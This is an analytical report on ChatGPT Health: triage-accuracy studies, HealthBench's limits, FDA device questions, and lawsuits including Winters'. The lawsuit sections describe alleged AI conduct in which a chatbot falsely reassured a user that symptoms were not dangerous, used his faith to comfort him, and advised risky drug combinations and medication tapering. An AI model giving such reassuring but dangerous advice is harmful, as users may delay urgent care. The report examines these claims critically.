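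Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that models that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases. Telling everyone to go to the hospital would eliminate missed emergencies, so a low rate of under-triage is impressive only if over-triage is low too.

The study has limits as evidence about ChatGPT Health. It tested models through programming interfaces rather than consumer products, so it couldn't check features such as the crisis banner. An AI model wrote the patients' messages, which were typically more than 500 words long and contained every relevant fact. Two of the authors are employees of Microsoft, which offers a competing health assistant, and a third is a Microsoft contractor.

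### Has anyone retested ChatGPT Health?

In February, Mount Sinai announced that the team planned to evaluate updated versions of the product. The team does not appear to have published a retest or a formal reply to the Macquarie replication. OpenAI has since replaced the models. In June, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 Instant had become better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. It cited HealthBench and its panel of physicians but didn't report results for the asthma or diabetes cases.

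*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* provides the closest outside evidence on a newer model. It tested chatbots on questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 7 of 150 responses (4.7%), including 4 of the 50 high-risk responses (8%). Because the high-risk sample was so small, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The test covered general-purpose chatbots, so it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem in its health product.

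### What the triage tests show about HealthBench

None of these researchers ran HealthBench on the systems they tested, so they can't say how well its scores predict the quality of triage advice. But their results show that a system can do well on average and still have serious failures concentrated in a few cases. In the main Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health gave acceptable advice in 81% of its 960 responses, a share calculated from the study's figures. It advised too little urgency in 46 responses, and 33 of those concerned just two patients.

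A cluster like this would barely change a HealthBench score, since even a broad decline in emergency advice moves the score only slightly. If a model scored 0.50 lower than it should on 10 conversations about worsening asthma, its average on the 482 emergency conversations would fall by about 0.01, which a developer would probably attribute to chance. The Mount Sinai researchers found the asthma problem because they asked about the same patient 32 times and reported the result separately.

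Average accuracy can be misleading about safety. The psychiatric models chose the right triage level only 53% of the time but missed few emergencies. ChatGPT Health was right on 66% of Mount Sinai's clear cases but missed half of the emergencies. The cases differ too much to rank the systems, but they show why someone concerned about safety needs separate results for emergencies.

ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate depends on which responses are counted. It was 88% for the asthma patient, 52% for the two original emergencies, 9% for all cases with one correct level, and 5% for all 960 responses. All four figures are correct, but quoting only a high one can mislead as much as quoting only a low average. The choice of figure matters when comparing the product with other tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage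 rates of 2% to 17.2% in studies of such tools. Those rates cover patients with both mild and serious problems, so the closest match is the 5% rather than the 52%, although the studies defined under-triage in different ways.

HealthBench cannot test the crisis banner, because the banner is a separate feature that OpenAI built into the product. A model could get full marks for its reply to a suicidal user even if the product failed to show the banner.

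## What do legal analysts say the evidence establishes?

Lawyers who have written about HealthBench consider it useful evidence of what a model can do, but not proof that a consumer product is safe. No US regulator is known to have demanded such proof before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. Whether the law required it depends on whether the product is a medical device, which neither the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor a court appears to have decided. In July 2026, a former pastor asked a California court to suspend the product until independent auditors find it safe.

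### A law firm follows HealthBench to the product

Epstein Becker Green, a US law firm that advises healthcare companies, published two posts about HealthBench in June 2025 and a third after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health.

In the first, *HealthBench: Advancing the Standard for Evaluating AI in Health Care*, the firm says multiple-choice exams had given a "fundamentally misleading picture" of whether AI was ready for healthcare. It credits HealthBench with testing models in realistic conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. It also says good benchmarks can reveal risks before a model reaches patients and provide "baselines for regulatory review and compliance".

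In the 2026 post, Epstein Becker Green writes that the HealthBench efforts "have graduated into ChatGPT Health". The word "graduated" is generous, because OpenAI never named a score that the product had to reach. Later in the post, the firm more carefully says that benchmarks measure ability "in controlled settings", whereas consumer use will show how AI performs in actual healthcare decisions.

That describes the evidence fairly, but it means users supply the missing evidence by relying on the product. It also assumes someone will find out what happened to them. If a man with chest pain asks ChatGPT for advice and closes the app, OpenAI has a record of the conversation but not of whether he went to the hospital.

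The same post states that "several major hospitals" had started rolling out ChatGPT Health across their teams. This appears to confuse ChatGPT Health, the consumer product, with ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version for organizations. OpenAI names AdventHealth, HCA Healthcare, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and others as early users of ChatGPT for Healthcare, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare* lists the same institutions. Readers of the post might conclude that hospitals had examined and approved the consumer product.

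### What HealthBench could help regulators decide

State laws allow only licensed professionals to practice medicine. In its 2025 post *HealthBench: Exploring Its Implications and Future in Health Care*, Epstein Becker Green suggests that HealthBench can help assess when an AI system goes beyond giving general health information and begins practicing medicine.

HealthBench's conversations would be good material for judging whether a chatbot's replies amount to practicing medicine, but its scores would not. Suppose a woman writes that her blood pressure pills make her dizzy. One reply explains that dizziness is a common side effect and tells her to call her pharmacist, while another tells her to take half the dose. The second looks much more like practicing medicine. A HealthBench rubric would measure whether each reply was good advice, and a physician might well award points for specific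 instructions. A state medical board would have to make its own judgments, perhaps by having lawyers and doctors sort the replies by how close they come to practicing medicine.

The firm added in 2026 that access to a user's records "raises the stakes considerably", since personalized answers come closer to what regulators might consider medical advice. HealthBench provides little evidence on this point because none of its conversations is connected to a user's records.

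Epstein Becker Green also discusses the EU's AI Act, which sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that may include AI used in healthcare. The firm considers HealthBench's results directly relevant to the duties on risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. This is convincing for the first two, because a developer has to test its system and document the results. It is less convincing for human oversight, since HealthBench involves nobody who could catch a bad answer before a patient acts on it. The point is also theoretical for now, because OpenAI left the European Economic Area out of the January launch and opened the July version only to US adults.

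For liability, the firm is most interested in HealthBench's worst-case results, which it says can reveal serious gaps in reliability. This makes sense because an injured patient sues over one answer, and a good average score is little defense if that answer was dangerous.

The second post also states the benchmark's main limit, which is that HealthBench "does not directly measure health outcomes". It calls for real-world studies of health, time saved, cost and user satisfaction. The firm published the post almost seven months before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, so OpenAI could have known that even lawyers who admired the benchmark wanted more evidence.

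### Who bears the risk of a wrong answer?

The law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes OpenAI's terms, in which the company says it does not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosing or treating any health problem. The firm concludes that such terms leave users to judge the information for themselves, "largely at their own risk". A doctor owes patients professional duties and can lose a license or face a malpractice claim, whereas the firm says that only a contract governs the relationship between a user and a consumer AI platform.

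That last statement is too strong. The firm's own post lists consumer protection laws that might apply to these products, and people who say ChatGPT harmed them are suing for negligence and defective design. But a user would have to persuade a court that medical or product liability law covers a chatbot, which a patient suing a negligent doctor doesn't have to do.

OpenAI's usage policies go further than the disclaimer. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* cites a report that people may not use ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which opened the pastor's lawsuit, dates this restriction to October 29, 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. A user who asks what an abnormal liver test means, with no doctor involved, is doing what OpenAI advertised. Whether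 this also breaks the policy depends on whether the question counts as a request for medical advice or only for information.

The disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis also fits poorly with HealthBench, which OpenAI used to support the launch. Hundreds of the benchmark's users ask what might be causing their symptoms or how urgently they need care, and HealthBench tests the answers they get.

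OpenAI still has good reason to run such a test. It knows that people will ask about their symptoms regardless of its terms, so it would be irresponsible not to check the answers. Carmakers likewise crash-test cars that they don't intend anyone to crash. But a carmaker that advertises its crash-test rating is telling buyers that they can count on the car in a crash. Similarly, when OpenAI cited HealthBench in an announcement to consumers, it encouraged them to trust the kind of answer that it tells them in its terms not to rely on.

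### The argument that ChatGPT Health is a medical device

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product, including software, can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease. A chatbot that a company offers for planning meals would normally not be a device, but the same model probably would be if the company offered it for detecting skin cancer.

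Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that ChatGPT Health meets the definition in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, which the health law center at Harvard published in May 2026. Martin was a student fellow there and Peile a second-year law student. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A maker's own statement of intended use doesn't settle the matter. The FDA can consider any relevant source, including a product's design and what the maker knows about how customers use it.
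2. OpenAI knows that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health, and some will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish.
3. If OpenAI has not built in safeguards to prevent this, their absence is a deliberate feature of the design.
4. The intended use therefore includes diagnosis based on symptoms, despite the disclaimer.
5. One function intended for diagnosis is enough to bring the product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle.

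The first step is the strongest. If a disclaimer were decisive, any company could avoid regulation by adding a sentence to its website.

The third and fourth steps are weaker, because a company can know that customers will do something without intending it. Search engines have answered questions about coughs and blemishes for decades, and their owners know it. If that knowledge were enough, a search engine would be a medical device too. Martin and Peile could reply that ChatGPT Health has a medical name, reads the user's records and tailors its answers to them. Those features help their case more than the missing safeguards do, because they are choices OpenAI made about what to offer.

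It is also unclear how many safeguards would satisfy the analysts. In the Mount Sinai tests, ChatGPT Health sent every patient with a stroke or severe allergic reaction to the emergency room, which is a kind of safeguard, but it usually failed to send the asthma patient. A product that refused to discuss symptoms would fit its disclaimer better but would not help the stroke patients.

Martin and Peile conclude that the FDA should be obligated to act. Whether ChatGPT Health is a device is a separate question, because the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk products. The best argument for leaving ChatGPT Health alone relies on that discretion.

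### The argument for leaving it alone

The FDA revised two guidance documents on January 6, 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. One covers general wellness products and the other covers clinical decision support software, which helps people make decisions about care. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency made the changes without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for revisions of this size. Neither document specifically mentions AI, although FDA Commissioner Martin Makary presented both as promoting AI innovation.

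OpenAI's better defense is the wellness guidance. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the updated guidance keeps the FDA's policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as being for "personal wellness", and several of its uses fit that description well. For example, someone who asks how her sleep affects her running gets roughly what a fitness app provides.

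Other uses fit less well. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that even lower-risk software can attract FDA oversight if its claims or functions suggest clinical decision-making or time-critical use, or refer to disease. A question about whether chest pain can wait until morning is time-critical. A summary of care instructions after heart surgery refers to disease, and so do many explanations of lab results.

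The guidance on decision support helps OpenAI more with ChatGPT for Healthcare than with a product for patients. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA now plans to be more lenient toward some of the rest. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) says that this leniency covers certain software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment "to a health care provider". A doctor, unlike a patient using the software alone, can check the recommendation by examining the patient.

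McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, writes that the danger to OpenAI comes instead from professional use of ChatGPT Health, which could attract the FDA's attention. Both views can be right, because a professional is more likely than a patient to use the software for diagnosis, and the FDA isn't lenient toward every tool for professionals.

Lawyers also disagree about how much changed in January. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says the FDA has become more flexible in some areas but has not rewritten its policies wholesale. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that guidance describes the agency's current thinking and doesn't create legally enforceable duties. A future FDA could therefore take a stricter view of ChatGPT Health without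 any change in the statute.

On balance, OpenAI had reasonable grounds to expect that the FDA would not intervene in January, because the wellness policy covers part of the product and the agency was visibly moving toward less regulation. Those grounds do not establish that ChatGPT Health falls outside the device definition or that it is safe. OpenAI's position is weakest on symptom questions, which are among the best-represented consumer questions in HealthBench.

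### What evidence would a device review require?

The requirements would depend on the risk and the purpose OpenAI declared. If OpenAI said the product explained lab results, reviewers would want to know whether the explanations were correct and whether patients understood them. If OpenAI said it told people when to go to the emergency room, reviewers would want to know how often it missed an emergency, probably broken down by condition.

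Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that on January 7, the day OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The guidance had adopted principles, developed by regulators from several countries, that divide the evidence into three parts. The withdrawal removed advice to companies but not the legal requirement that devices be safe and effective. The three parts are still useful for judging how much of the evidence HealthBench would have given OpenAI.

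| Part of the evaluation | Applied to ChatGPT Health | What HealthBench offers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical association: does the output have an accepted medical basis? | Does the advice agree with established medicine? | Criteria based on physicians' opinions, with no requirement to cite a guideline |
| Analytical validation: does the software process its input correctly? | Does the product find the right lab result, read it correctly and give consistent answers? | Scores for models on written conversations, without connected records |
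| Clinical validation: does the output serve its purpose for the intended patients? | Do users understand the advice and make better decisions? | Nothing directly |

HealthBench would be a reasonable supporting document in such a review. It covers far more situations than a small clinical study could, and a regulator could use its weakest results to decide what to examine more closely. But a reviewer would also want tests of the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and how it displays warnings.

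Frequent updates would be another difficulty. Free users of ChatGPT received two new models between March and May 2026. A study of real patients can take longer than that, so the tested version might no longer exist when the study ends. A benchmark can be run on a new model within hours. A sensible review might therefore require one substantial study with patients, and then quicker tests after each update to check that nothing important has become worse.

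ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* recommends that developers of consumer health tools commission independent audits before release, whether or not a regulator asks for them. It also tells them to document when they ran safety tests, because plaintiffs' lawyers will probably demand those records. HealthBench would not count as an independent audit, since OpenAI built it and publishes the scores of its own models.

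### Negligence claims against doctors

In *ChatGPT Health* (2026), published two days after the January announcement, the British law firm Clyde & Co considers what the product might mean for doctors. The firm expects cases in which a patient arrives with a fixed, "AI-backed" idea of the diagnosis and later criticizes the doctor for not following it.

English courts would assess the doctor by the tests from the cases *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. A doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. A HealthBench score would contribute very little to either test. Suppose ChatGPT suggested a scan, the doctor decided against it, and the patient turned out to have a tumor. The court would ask whether responsible doctors would have ordered the scan for that patient. The average quality of a model's answers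 in 5,000 other conversations doesn't show this, even if the model outscored physicians.

Clyde & Co also thinks the name "ChatGPT Health" will suggest to users that the product specializes in medicine. It notes that an AI system's ability to adapt to one person's circumstances "is not as well tested" as its ability to interpret images, although ChatGPT Health appears to target that gap. This is the closest the firm comes to criticizing OpenAI's evidence.

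Patients who want to sue OpenAI itself would also face uncertainty over whether generative AI counts as a "product" under UK law. Clyde & Co wrote as if UK users could use ChatGPT Health without connecting their records, but OpenAI had excluded the United Kingdom from the launch. For now, the firm's concerns apply to ordinary ChatGPT, which British patients already use for health questions.

### The Winters lawsuit

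Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court in July 2026. The complaint is dated July 21, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives July 22 as the filing date. OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to US adults on July 23, so the suit did not delay the release.

Winters began using GPT-4o, an older model, in June 2024. According to the complaint, he uploaded X-rays and lab results and got back a diagnosis of dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. He also allegedly got advice to rest in a recliner, avoid moving much, and treat his dizzy spells as serious only after another eight to ten episodes. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, he got the reply that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later, on July 13, 2025, blood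 clots in both lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots.

No court has tested these allegations, and they concern events six months before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Tech Justice Law, one of the organizations representing Winters, tries to connect those events to ChatGPT Health by alleging that the newer product shares GPT-4o's "foundational architecture". The public evidence suggests that ChatGPT Health used newer GPT-5 models in both January and July. Even if Winters proves everything he says about GPT-4o, he will need separate evidence that the current product is dangerous.

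His lawyers cite the Mount Sinai study for this, including its finding, based on two patients, that ChatGPT Health missed more than half of emergencies. They also write in the complaint that a newer model "didn't clear a 70% success rate" on realistic conversations "last August". They don't name the test, but the figure resembles the 67.2 that GPT-5 thinking scored on HealthBench in August 2025. If that is the source, they misread it, because a HealthBench score is the share of available points earned, not the percentage of answers that were successful.

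HealthBench could be more useful to Winters as evidence of what OpenAI knew. When OpenAI published the benchmark in May 2025, two months before his collapse, o3 scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o. His lawyers could argue that OpenAI knew from its own test that the model he was using gave much weaker health answers than o3, which it already had. OpenAI could reply that a low score often reflects missing detail and doesn't show that an answer was dangerous. But OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o made about six times as many errors as o3 in high-stakes situations, which would be harder to rebut. It published that comparison after Winters' injury, so a court would want to know when OpenAI first had the figures.

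### What Winters wants the court to order

Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and the unlicensed practice of medicine. He seeks damages and a court order making OpenAI pause its consumer health products until independent third parties find them safe "through comprehensive safety audits". The complaint does not specify what an auditor should test or how many errors would be acceptable, so a court that granted the request would have to decide both.

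He also wants ChatGPT to refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way around the refusal. That product would score badly on HealthBench, where physicians award points for useful answers to many of these questions. Refusals would have prevented the reassurance that Winters says he received, but they could also fail to warn someone who doesn't realize they are having a heart attack, unless they told people when to call an ambulance.

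The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* quotes OpenAI's response to the lawsuit, which says that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never be a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment. This repeats the disclaimer, and Winters's lawyers dispute that a disclaimer is enough when the model then gives detailed personal advice. OpenAI added that it is an oversimplification to treat chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions". That point could matter in court, because Winters has to show that the advice caused his injury and that he would otherwise have sought care in time.

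ArentFox Schiff reports that the court has since grouped the suit with other cases against OpenAI. The group began in February 2026, when a judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle questions the cases share, such as whether a chatbot is a product. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the court has ruled on Winters' claims or ordered a pause.

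The Next Web reports that his may be the first known suit seeking to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice, but an earlier one made a similar claim. In May 2026, the family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in the same court, alleging that he followed ChatGPT's advice about combining drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* reports that they too want ChatGPT Health paused. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a later case in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce her epilepsy medication before her death.

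All three cases involve harm that HealthBench is poorly suited to detect. Winters says the model gave disclaimers less often as his conversations grew longer, and used his religious faith to reassure him over several months. HealthBench can't reveal such a gradual change because it grades one reply to a short conversation.

### Can a benchmark score support an advertising claim?

Epstein Becker Green, ArentFox Schiff and Clyde & Co do not address whether a benchmark score can support an advertising claim. Epstein Becker Green says federal and state consumer protection laws may apply to these products, but it discusses those laws mainly in connection with privacy. US advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. For health claims, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law, expects reliable scientific evidence, and it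 generally expects human trials for a claim that a product improves health.

The answer should depend on the claim. The first and third rows below paraphrase what OpenAI said in January, the second is a claim it made in 2025, and the fourth is hypothetical.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Is HealthBench enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI evaluates the model using HealthBench | Records showing that it did | Yes |
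| Models outperform physicians in writing answers to HealthBench questions | A fair comparison on those questions | Yes, for the models tested |
| People can trust the support that ChatGPT Health gives | Depends on what consumers take "trust" to mean | At most in part |
| People who use ChatGPT Health make better medical decisions | A trial with users | No |

State officials are now challenging broad assurances like the third claim, which a company might defend as too vague to prove false. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over what they call unfounded claims of safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states also accuse the company of falsely presenting its product as "trustworthy and reliable" and list dangerous medical advice among the harms. The suits cover ChatGPT as a whole and raise many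 other issues, including children's data, so they may never produce a ruling on health benchmarks.

Winters makes a similar claim under California's unfair competition law, which also covers misleading advertising. He says OpenAI promoted GPT-4o's safety features while knowing they routinely failed. To win on this point, he would have to identify what OpenAI told the public about that model. OpenAI's later statements about HealthBench and ChatGPT Health can't have misled him before July 2025.

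A true statement can also mislead consumers. OpenAI's January wording did not make clear whether the company had evaluated the model or ChatGPT Health itself, and at least one news outlet took it to mean the product. If a reporter read it that way, many consumers probably did too, and a court would give more weight to their understanding than to the literal wording. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by adding a sentence saying whether it had run HealthBench on the finished product.
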